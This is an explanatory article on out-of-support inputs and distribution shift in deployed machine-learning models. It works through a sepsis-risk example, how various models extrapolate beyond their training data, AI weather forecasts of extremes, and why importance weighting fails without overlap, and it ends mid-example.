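# Out-of-support inputs in deployed machine-learning models: detecting them and why they are hard to adapt to

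## What it means for an input to fall outside the training data

A supervised machine-learning model is a function that developers fit to examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, with a label, such as a diagnosis or the name of an object. In deployment, the model receives inputs without labels and predicts a label for each. The standard theory assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, meaning the same kinds of input in the same proportions. Researchers call any departure from this a distribution shift. Some shifts only change the proportions, while others introduce out-of-support inputs, which come from a region where the training data had no examples.

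When only the proportions of different kinds of input change, developers can often correct for it by giving some training examples more weight. For an out-of-support input, there are no corresponding examples to reweight, and the training data don't determine the right answer, but the model still produces a prediction.

### Support, overlap and the density ratio

An invented example makes the definitions concrete. A hospital has a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a single input, the patient's age. Its developers trained it on patients evenly spread over ages 20 to 60. The hospital uses it on patients evenly spread over ages 40 to 80. (The set-up simplifies an illustration that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, used to introduce a method for monitoring deployed models.)

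The input distribution describes how likely each input is to occur. For a continuous quantity such as age, it is a density, here the probability per year of age. The training density at age $x$ is $p_{tr}(x)$, and the deployment density is $p_{de}(x)$. Each spreads a total probability of 1 evenly over 40 years, so it equals 1/40 inside its own range and 0 outside it.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs where its density is positive. For the training data, this is $S_{tr} = \{x : p_{tr}(x) > 0\}$. In the example, the training support runs from age 20 to 60 and the deployment support from 40 to 80. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses a more careful definition that also covers distributions without a density. Under it, a point is in the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. The two definitions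 can differ on boundary points, such as a patient aged exactly 60, but this doesn't matter in the example.

Overlap requires that every input possible in deployment also had positive density in training, so that $p_{tr}(x) > 0$ wherever $p_{de}(x) > 0$. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), an earlier version of Chen and Xia's paper, lists absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling as versions of this condition. The sepsis model fails the condition because patients over 60 occur in deployment but were absent from training.

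The density ratio divides one density by the other:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{de}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for ages 20 to 40} \\ 1 & \text{for ages 40 to 60} \\ \text{undefined} & \text{for ages 60 to 80} \end{cases}$$

Between ages 20 and 40, the numerator is zero because the hospital no longer treats such patients. Between 40 and 60, both densities are 1/40, so the ratio is 1. Past 60, the ratio is undefined because the denominator is zero. The ratio averages 1/2 over the training patients, whereas under overlap it always averages 1. The missing half is the share of deployed patients who are over 60. Developers use this ratio to weight training examples, so the weighted data still leaves out these patients.

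### Four ways two supports can relate

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, sort distribution shifts by how the two supports relate. With the training ages fixed at 20 to 60, their four cases look like this:

| Relation of the supports | Deployment ages | Deployed patients outside the training support |
|---|---|---|
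| Equal | 20 to 60, in other proportions | none |
| Training wider | 30 to 50 | none |
| Deployment wider | 20 to 80, evenly spread | one third |
| Partial overlap | 40 to 80, evenly spread | one half |

The running example belongs in the last row. Overlap holds in the first two rows and fails in the other two. The condition is one-sided because training data for inputs that never occur in deployment may be wasteful, but they leave no deployment input uncovered. Fang and colleagues accordingly split the deployment support into an in-training part (ages 40 to 60 here) and an out-of-training part (60 to 80). They ignore differences of zero probability, so a single exceptional age would not move an example to another row. Their list does not include supports with nothing in common, such as those of a model trained on adults and used only on children.

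They consider the last two cases more common nowadays and blame biases in data collection. A class often has several subclasses, and a training set can easily miss some of them. This is a judgement they do not quantify, but it is at least plausible that collectors miss whole groups more often than they sample every group in the wrong proportion.

### Three changes in the patients

Suppose first that the ages still run from 20 to 60 but half of the deployed patients are now in their forties, against a quarter in training. The density ratio is 2 for patients in their forties and 2/3 for everyone else. It is finite everywhere, and every deployed patient has counterparts of the same age in the training data. This is a mild covariate shift. Covariate shift in general means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same, or in symbols

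$$p_{tr}(x) \neq p_{de}(x), \qquad p_{tr}(y \mid x) = p_{de}(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ given input $x$. The name comes from statistics, where inputs are covariates. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls it the natural assumption where one believes that the input causes the label.

If 75-year-olds then appear in deployment, the change can still be a covariate shift, because the definition doesn't require the training and deployment inputs to overlap. The textbook's example is a classifier of cats and dogs trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, which looks very much like a case without overlap. But the ratio at age 75 is undefined. A shift is called an extreme covariate shift when a non-negligible share of deployment inputs lies outside the training support.

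In the third change, the distribution of ages stays the same, but a new microbe spreads and raises the risk of sepsis at age 45 from, say, 2 per cent to 6. This is a concept shift, because $p(y \mid x)$ has changed. The density ratio is 1 everywhere, so a check on the ages of incoming patients would not detect the shift. The training data still contain plenty of 45-year-olds, but their labels reflect the old risk.

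In the second case, though, the hospital cannot tell from its training data whether the relation between age and risk has stayed the same. *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (2012) notes that learning about one distribution from a sample of another is impossible in general, because the two may be unrelated. It adopts covariate shift, a notion it credits to Shimodaira (2000), as one relation that makes the problem solvable. This assumption works where training and deployment inputs overlap, but the training data cannot test it outside the training support. Chen and Xia prove that when deployment puts probability outside that support, the average of a training-side conditional probability over deployment inputs is arbitrary. This is because the training distribution fixes $p_{tr}(y \mid x)$ only up to sets of inputs to which it gives zero probability, and all ages over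 60 together are such a set.

In the example, suppose that the average risk among patients aged 40 to 60 is 4 per cent. Patients over 60 make up the other half of the deployed population, and the training data are consistent with any average risk for them from 0 to 100 per cent. The average over all deployed patients could therefore be anything from 2 to 52 per cent. Because 75-year-olds had a definite risk of sepsis even if nobody recorded it, the claim that their risk has not changed is meaningful, but the training data cannot confirm or refute it. Once patients over 60 arrive, distinguishing covariate shift from concept shift requires medical knowledge about those patients.

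Chen and Xia redefine concept shift so that it is well defined even when the supports differ. Their version uses entropic optimal transport, which keeps the total distance low, to pair deployment inputs with mostly nearby training inputs. It then compares the label distributions within each pair. This requires labels from deployment, and it measures something somewhat different from the original definition. For a 75-year-old, it measures how her risk differs from that of the younger patients she is paired with, which combines any real change in the relation between inputs and labels with the ordinary effect of age.

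The line between mild and extreme shifts is also less sharp in practice than in the definitions. Prinster and colleagues call out-of-support shifts "extreme", but they concede that the distinction can be gradual, specific to the problem and sometimes up to the user. Their working test for a mild shift is whether the model's prediction intervals, once corrected for the shift, still contain the true label at the promised rate without growing to cover every possible label. A shift towards ages that are very rare in the training data could fail this test for a while even though overlap holds.

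### Rare inputs

Thin coverage is easy to confuse with no coverage. If one training patient in a thousand came from ages 60 to 80, evenly spread, the training support would reach 80 and overlap would hold. The density ratio past 60 would be about 500, so a few old patients would have to represent half of the deployed population. But the ratio would be finite, and collecting more data from the same source would eventually supply enough old patients. In the original example, no amount of further data from that source would help.

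A developer with a finite sample cannot always tell which of these situations she is in. With 500 training patients, the modified source yields nobody over 60 about 61 per cent of the time, and the dataset then looks just like one from the original source. The developer therefore has to estimate where the support ends. This gets harder with more input variables, because a combination of values can lie outside the support even when each value is common. If every training patient under 40 had healthy kidneys, then a 30-year-old with kidney failure is an out-of-support input, even if the data include many 30-year-olds and many patients with kidney failure.

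### New classes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input comes from somewhere other than the training distribution. Much of its research concerns images of new classes, which the literature calls semantic shift, rather than cases like the 75-year-olds. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) uses a driving example to distinguish semantic shift from a change in conditions. A model trained on sunny roads should still recognise a car in snow, but it should reject an image of a deer, a class that was not in its training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of change as independent axes, with an unknown object such as a bicycle on one and night-time driving on the other.

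No label on the classifier's list is correct for the deer. For the 75-year-old, either "sepsis" or "no sepsis" is correct, but the model lacks evidence about which.

An input can belong to a new class and also look unlike the training data, as pictures of a new class usually do. Definitions in the literature differ slightly on this. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that a change in the classes naturally brings a change in the inputs. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, define semantic shift as new classes with roughly the same input distribution. Fang and colleagues define support over pairs of input and label, so they also count a familiar input with an unfamiliar label as outside the support. Under the definition above, which uses inputs alone, that input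 is inside the support.

Yang and colleagues describe new classes as the mainstream target of OOD detection, and the benchmarks reflect this. In a typical one, the training data is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the detector must pick out images from a dataset that shares none of those classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a broad benchmark, also has a setting with shifted images of known classes, but it counts them as in-distribution, so a detector that flags a blurry photograph of a dog makes an error. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch the 75-year-old, whose label is also one of the known classes.

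### Generalise or flag?

The scoring rule for the blurry dog reflects one position in a dispute over how to handle shifted inputs of known classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that models should generalise to these inputs. Models are meant to work beyond their exact training distribution, and a benchmark that treats shifted inputs as foreign contradicts that aim. In practice, flagging shifted inputs can also discard correct predictions. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compares seven detection algorithms and finds that none can reject a large share of new-class images without also rejecting a large share of shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

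*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also describes a conflict between making a model robust to a change and using its predictions to detect that change. Engineers build image models so that irrelevant changes, such as an object's position in the frame, have little effect on the prediction. The better they succeed, the less useful the prediction is for detecting such changes. And training a model to be uncertain on foreign inputs often makes it generalise worse under covariate shift. I take this as an objection to flagging inputs through the model's own predictions. It leaves open whether something else should flag them.

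The case for flagging comes mostly from medicine. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on photographs free of rulers, ink marks and colour charts, then treated 2,358 photographs with ink and 8,964 with colour charts as OOD. Classification accuracy fell substantially, even though the two classes had not changed. They argue that a covariate shift can hide or distort the cues a diagnosis depends on, so that the task has no good answer for that image. Even a correct output may then be a coincidence, so rejecting it is not necessarily a loss. However, coincidence is a poor explanation if a classifier stays as accurate on a large set of shifted images as it was on the original ones, though checking this requires labels for the shifted images. Anthony and colleagues accept that shifts run along a continuum from harmless to disastrous, with no agreed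 boundary.

Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial and define OOD inputs as those to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. Which inputs those are depends on the application. In ordinary image classification, they are mostly inputs from new classes. For high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, Yang and colleagues accept a much stricter rule, under which the model predicts only for inputs from the training distribution.

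Much of the disagreement seems to come from the examples each side has in mind. Anyone can see that a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. This knowledge comes from outside the training data, and it justifies applying the learned relation between image and label to blurred images. Nobody can similarly see the risk of sepsis at 75 by looking at the records of patients under 60. Unless clinicians can give a reason to extend the age curve, the argument for generalising does not apply to patients over 60, and the hospital has good grounds to flag them.

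## What trained models output where they had no data

A trained model is a formula that gives an output for every input, so the hospital's model returns a risk for a 75-year-old too. Past age 60, the formula's shape depends on the type of model and how the developers trained it.

Suppose the risk of sepsis in the training records is 5 per cent at age 55, 8 per cent at age 60, and 2.5 per cent on average across all patients. A decision tree, a Gaussian process and a neural network can each fit these records reasonably well but could predict risks of about 6.5, 2.5 and 22 per cent, respectively, for a 75-year-old.

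### Three models, three answers

A decision tree splits the training patients into groups at a series of age thresholds and predicts the average risk in each group. The training algorithm only places thresholds between ages that occur in the data. If the last threshold is 55, the final group has no upper age limit, so the tree predicts about 6.5 per cent, the average for training patients aged 55 to 60, at both 75 and 95. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, so their predictions are also constant past the last threshold.

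A Gaussian process treats the unknown risk curve as a random function. Developers choose a prior mean $m$, which is the prediction before any data arrive, and a kernel, which states how strongly the curve's values at two inputs vary together. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between the two inputs. A common one is

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

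where $s$ is the typical distance of the curve from its prior mean and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. For a new input $x_*$, the prediction and its variance are

$$\mu(x_*) = m + k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - m), \qquad v(x_*) = s^2 - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

Here $y$ is the vector of training labels, $\sigma^2$ is their noise variance, $K$ contains the kernel values between training patients, and $k_*$ contains those between the new patient and each training patient. Far from the data, every entry of $k_*$ approaches zero, so the prediction returns to $m$ and the variance to $s^2$, their values without any data. With a length scale of 5 years, the correlation between ages 60 and 75 is about 0.01. If the developers set the prior mean to the training average, the model predicts roughly 2.5 per cent at 75, with a very wide error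 bar.

The error bar usefully warns the user, but its width also depends on the kernel. With a length scale of 20 years, the correlation would be about 0.75, and the error bar for the same patient would be much narrower. Developers usually fit the length scale to the training data, and data from patients under 60 cannot show how quickly the risk changes after 60.

A neural network alternates linear steps with a nonlinear function called an activation. The ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula, plus a constant, in each. With a single input such as age, its graph is a chain of straight segments. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that every ray from the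 origin eventually enters one region and stays there, so the last segment continues forever. When the network predicts a probability, the straight segments usually describe the log-odds. A risk of 8 per cent at age 60 is a log-odds of −2.44, and if the last segment rises by 0.08 a year from there, the network outputs 22 per cent at age 75.

### How soon ReLU networks become linear

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, in practice, networks become linear almost as soon as inputs leave the training range, although a ray could in principle cross many regions before it reaches the last one. When they trained ReLU networks on nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, the lines always explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also prove a version of this for two-layer networks of unlimited width,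 trained with squared loss in very small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, and its deviation from that constant shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$. In their experiments, networks of other depths and widths did the same.

A ReLU network can match a function outside its training data only if that function is close to linear along directions from the origin. Xu and colleagues' networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, and did well on linear ones only when the training data were varied enough. Their theorem for linear functions requires training inputs in every direction from the origin. When they held one input variable constant or restricted some to a single sign, errors outside the data were much larger. They compare this to a photo collection that shows camels only in deserts and so lacks some combinations of features.

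The shape of a network's output outside its training range also depends on its activation function. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on $y = x^2$ between −3 and 3. All three fitted the curve almost exactly inside that range and diverged from it immediately outside. The ReLU network continued roughly along the line $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36. A network with sigmoid activations, which flatten at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

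The third network used GELU, an activation common in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A single GELU unit flattens on one side, but the trained network contained units that flattened on opposite sides, so its output kept growing in both directions. At 200 and −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the true value is 40,000. Between −6 and 6 it followed the parabola more closely than the other two networks did, so a check just outside the data would have favoured GELU even though the network had not learned to square numbers.

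Rocha and colleagues also describe a ReLU network that extrapolates with almost no error. It was trained on $|x|$ over a range that includes zero, so the training data contain part of each of the two straight lines that make up the function. They conclude that a network extrapolates correctly when it can represent the true function exactly and the data show which function it is. The hospital's records cannot show whether the log-odds of sepsis stay linear past 60.

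### Growing confidence far from the data

A classifier turns one score per class into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, the probability of the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{f_1}}{e^{f_1} + e^{f_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f_1 - f_2)}},$$

so only the gap between the two scores matters. Take a ReLU network whose last linear region begins before age 60, with a score of $0.05x - 6$ for sepsis and $-0.03x + 1.24$ for no sepsis at age $x$. The last column is the probability of whichever class the network predicts.

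| Age | Score for sepsis | Score for no sepsis | Probability of sepsis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −3.00 | −0.56 | 8% | 92% |
| 75 | −2.25 | −1.01 | 22% | 78% |
| 90 | −1.50 | −1.46 | 49% | 51% |
| 120 | 0.00 | −2.36 | 91% | 91% |
| 150 | 1.50 | −3.26 | 99% | 99% |

If a clerk typed 150 instead of 50 for a patient's age, the network would report near-certain sepsis. The gap between the scores grows in proportion to the distance, and the softmax turns a large gap into a probability close to 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks in general. If no two classes have identical slopes within a region, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor pushes the confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes this happen at a greater distance. The theorem doesn't cover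 shorter distances, and in the table confidence falls for the first 30 years.

Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a classifier reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images because their pixel values exceeded the upper limit. When these values were clipped to the permitted range, the ordinary networks still gave over 95 per cent confidence on nearly all of the images. Penalising confidence on noise during training reduced this problem, but the network trained on house numbers still gave over 95 per cent confidence on half of the clipped images. For one of the four datasets, the penalty did not raise the factor needed to reach 99.9 per cent confidence.

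Hein and colleagues prove the opposite result for radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training inputs. Far from those inputs, all scores approach zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. A two-class sepsis model would then output a risk of about 50 per cent. This correctly reflects the lack of relevant training data, but a clinician who doesn't know how to read it could easily take it as an alarm.

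### Drifting back to a constant

Hein and colleagues measured lower confidence on ordinary images from other datasets. Their CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 95 per cent on its own test images and 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue that such drops are part of a wider pattern, in which a network's predictions often approach one fixed value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the constant prediction with the lowest average training loss. For a classifier, that prediction is the share of each class in the training data, so a sepsis model's predictions would drift towards 2.5 per cent.

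Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and product reviews, using three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could separate them, the closer the main network's predictions were to the best constant.

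They attribute this to the later layers, where training aligns the weights with a few directions that dominate the features of training inputs. The features of unfamiliar inputs point in other directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constant terms added at each layer. In the networks they examined, these added up to roughly the best constant.

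The evidence has some gaps. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues amplified the shift by keeping only shifted examples that the model had misclassified, which could select for unusual predictions. They also report cases where predictions moved further from the constant. This happened when images were deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier, and when speckled noise was added to photographs of faces. As the noise increased, a network that estimates age predicted older people. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate rough texture with wrinkles. The sepsis model's predictions might also move further from the constant for an unfamiliar patient with extreme values on a familiar warning sign.

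The constant also depends on the loss, which gives developers some control over it. In one experiment, a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong label scored −4, and declining to answer scored 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores −3.5 on average. A network trained to predict these scores therefore declined more often as Kang and colleagues added noise to the images, while a standard classifier kept naming classes.

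### When each pattern holds

The results on growing confidence and on drift to a constant are compatible because they concern different kinds of inputs outside the training data. Hein and colleagues let an input grow without limit in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues prove their main result for inputs of length at most 1, and their experiments use real images and text.

Rocha and colleagues expect outputs to diverge in networks with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. They expect outputs to drift to a constant in high dimensions, where a softmax or normalisation limits the values. This fits most of the evidence, but the conditions about normalisation and bounded outputs seem weaker than the others. Kang and colleagues found the same weakening signal in networks without normalisation, and a softmax output, though it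 cannot exceed 100 per cent, can still approach 100 per cent for the wrong class.

For the hospital, this suggests that a ReLU network with a few numerical inputs, such as age and blood values, will tend to extrapolate in straight lines. The predictions of a network that reads X-ray images are more likely to move towards the average, but Kang and colleagues concede that they cannot yet say when one can rely on this. Such errors can also be harder to notice because, as Rocha and colleagues point out, people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a wildly wrong one. For example, a prediction of 2.5 per cent would make the 75-year-old look like a typical low-risk patient.

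### A weather model without strong cyclones

With most real systems, researchers cannot check an extrapolation until the unfamiliar event happens. With weather archives, they can remove past events, train a model on the rest and compare its forecasts with the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere in short steps, using each forecast as the input for the next. "Gray swans" are events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data.

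The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which took out a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They also prepared four other training sets for comparison. In total, they trained 25 networks, five on each set, from different random starting weights. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

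| What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong tropical cyclones | Much the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones | Far too weak, barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | In that basin, many storms well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | In that basin, many storms well below 970 hPa |

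For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran 255 forecasts per training set, starting each of the five networks from 51 slightly different states. With the full or randomly reduced data, almost all of the forecasts reached Category 5, about a day late. When the training data had no strong cyclones, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and none had its pressure dropping below 980 hPa within five days. These networks predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and their output gave no sign of an error.

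Across all 20 storms, the networks trained without strong cyclones did reasonably well for about a day when the storm was still weak at the start of the forecast. Intensification then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the edge of the training data. When the storm was already strong at the start, the networks weakened it, apparently towards intensities they had been trained on. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. The random removal rules out a simple shortage of data as the cause.

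The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the other networks. Tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The networks had also seen pressures below 988 hPa in training, because the data still included storms outside the tropics, which often reach them. But those storms draw their energy from a different process and combine pressure and wind differently, and including them did not help. The training data lacked examples that combined such low pressure with a tropical cyclone's structure, a gap like the one in the example of the 30-year-old with kidney failure.

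Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean basin did help. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms matched the fully trained networks on 3 of the 13 test storms there. On the other 10, they did worse than the fully trained networks but much better than networks trained without any strong cyclones. So a model may still be able to predict events missing from one region's training data if the data contain events elsewhere that follow the same dynamics. Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of event, and they speculate that the result extends to other weather models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, whose comparison comes next, mention that the AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines whether this was a case of learning from other regions.

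### Record-breaking weather

Weather models in actual use train on all the storms in the archive, so the relevant test is how they handle record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European weather centre ECMWF. The comparison used all cases in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone.

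Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES on temperature overall, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record, as though their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the old record. Selecting cases by what happened can favour a model that forecasts too many extremes, so Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by what the models had forecast, and HRES was still more accurate.

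A later paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), disputes the ranking. It uses a statistical method to turn each model's forecasts into probability distributions and bases its score on those. On this score, GraphCast and the AI model FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. This result is compatible with a soft ceiling, because a forecast that is consistently too low can still show which days will be hottest, and a statistical correction can then recover much of the information.

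*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI models that forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one. These models beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat records in every region and at every lead time the study considered, even after the ensemble was statistically corrected. This casts doubt, at least for heat, on Zhang and colleagues' expectation that such models would face similar difficulties because they train on the same archive. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines how much such conflicting results depend on the evaluation method.

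AI models have also done well on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two operational ones outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, which introduces the model WeatherNext Cyclones, reports an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025. The model's training data included a worldwide database of historical cyclones.

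These results don't contradict the withheld-cyclone experiment, because these models had strong storms in their training data. Even a local record may not be an out-of-support input, since a temperature that is unprecedented in one place in March may be common there in July, or further south in March. The experiment with ocean basins suggests that a network can sometimes use such examples. The comparisons show that AI models can forecast many rare events well, but not how they perform when the training data contain nothing similar.

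### Transformers with known training data

The same uncertainty affects large language models. When a model has trained on most of the web, outsiders can rarely tell whether the training data contains a close match for a test question. Some researchers therefore train transformers from scratch on artificial data, so that they know exactly what is missing.

An early example is *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), on transformers that infer a mathematical function from examples in the prompt. A researcher can train such a model on some classes of function, such as straight lines and sine curves, and test it on a class left out of the training mixture. As the title indicates, the models' ability to pick the right class was narrow and depended on the mixture.

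*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) examines chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Models were trained on data from an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, then tested on inputs that differed from that data in task, length or format. The paper's hypothesis is that a model produces steps resembling those in its training data instead of applying a general procedure. The experiments support this for the models trained in the study, whose reasoning was brittle outside the training distribution.

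These experiments show that fluent intermediate steps do not prove that a model has learned a general rule. Because the researchers control the training data, they can rule out hidden copies of the test questions as the reason for a success, and unknown flaws in a web-sized dataset as the reason for a failure on a new task. Rocha and colleagues cite a much larger study by Delétang and colleagues with similar results. Across 20,910 trained models, the type of architecture predicted which ones would generalise beyond their training data, and in some cases large amounts of extra data and training produced no useful generalisation.

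Extrapolation is much harder to judge in a model trained on web text than in one trained on narrow data. A transformer trained on only one format has no opportunity to learn that format is irrelevant, whereas web text presents similar problems in thousands of formats. Broad training may therefore supply the variation that narrow training lacks. But when a web-trained model solves a seemingly new problem, the solution may rely on a similar problem in its training data, so the success is weak evidence of extrapolation.

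The definition of support is also less helpful for text. Almost no long prompt appears word for word in the training data, so deciding which prompts the data cover requires some measure of similarity. A more direct test would be to remove a whole kind of problem from a web-scale dataset and retrain the model, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. But training costs limited them to a single weather model, and retraining a large language model would cost far more.

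## Why reweighting the training data fails without overlap

When the mix of patients changes, developers can often use importance weighting to adapt a model without collecting new labels. This method multiplies the loss on each training patient by the density ratio, so a patient whose age is three times as common in deployment counts three times. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that many learning algorithms, including decision trees and neural networks, accept such weights without modification. Importance weighting works only under overlap, but it still returns a plausible number when overlap fails.

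### The step that needs overlap

Developers want a model with low risk, meaning a low expected loss on deployed patients. Let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be the loss of model $f$ on a patient with input $x$ and label $y$. Under covariate shift,

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(f) &= \int p_{de}(x)\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x]\; dx \\
&= \int p_{tr}(x)\, \frac{p_{de}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)}\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x]\; dx \\
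&= \mathbb{E}_{tr}\big[w(x)\, \ell(f(x), y)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line defines the risk. The second multiplies and divides by the training density, which requires overlap because the density cannot be zero where we divide by it. The third rewrites the integral as an average over training patients. This step relies on covariate shift, since the expected loss at each age must be the same in both populations. Once developers know the ratio, they can estimate this average from their labelled training data. To estimate the ratio, they need only unlabelled inputs from deployment.

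Without overlap, the weighted average covers only the training support. Fang and colleagues call it $J(f)$ and split the risk into two parts:

$$R(f) = J(f) + \int_{S_{de} \setminus S_{tr}} p_{de}(x)\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x]\; dx.$$

The integral runs over the deployment inputs outside the training support. If there are none, it is zero and $J(f) = R(f)$ for every model. If such inputs have positive probability and the loss is always positive, the integral is positive too, so $J(f) < R(f)$ for every model. Fang and colleagues prove both results for input-label pairs, so their version also covers shifts in which the relation between input and label changes. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is always positive because a network with finite scores never gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1. For error rates, $J(f)$ could equal $R(f)$, but only if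 the model made no mistakes on the missing patients.

Suppose the sepsis model errs on 5 per cent of patients aged 40 to 60 and 40 per cent of those aged 60 to 80.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True error in deployment | ½ × 5% + ½ × 40% | 22.5% |
| Weighted average over the training patients | ½ × 1 × 5% (ages 40 to 60) + 0 (ages 20 to 40) | 2.5% |
| The same with weights that sum to one | 2.5% ÷ ½ | 5% |

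The first estimate counts the model's prediction for every patient over 60 as correct. The second correctly gives the error among deployment patients aged 40 to 60, but not among all deployment patients. Neither estimate would change if the model were wrong about every patient over 60. Normalising the weights, a common step to stabilise the estimate, also hides that they average ½ instead of 1.

Other methods that use the density ratio need the same condition. *KMM-CP* (2026) states it for weighted conformal prediction, which builds prediction intervals.

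### The four squares

$J(f)$ leaves out the part of the risk that depends on what the model predicts for patients over 60. Weighted training ignores that part, so whether the model does well on those patients is a matter of luck. The low estimate would not matter if $J(f)$ were always half of $R(f)$, because the same model would then minimise both, as Fang and colleagues note.

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points in four squares arranged two by two. All points in a square have the same colour, red or blue, and a classifier has to predict a point's colour from its position. The 200 training points come from the two squares on the left, with red on top and blue below. Deployment points come evenly from all four squares. The squares on the right repeat the pattern in one version and reverse it in the other, so that the colours form a checkerboard.

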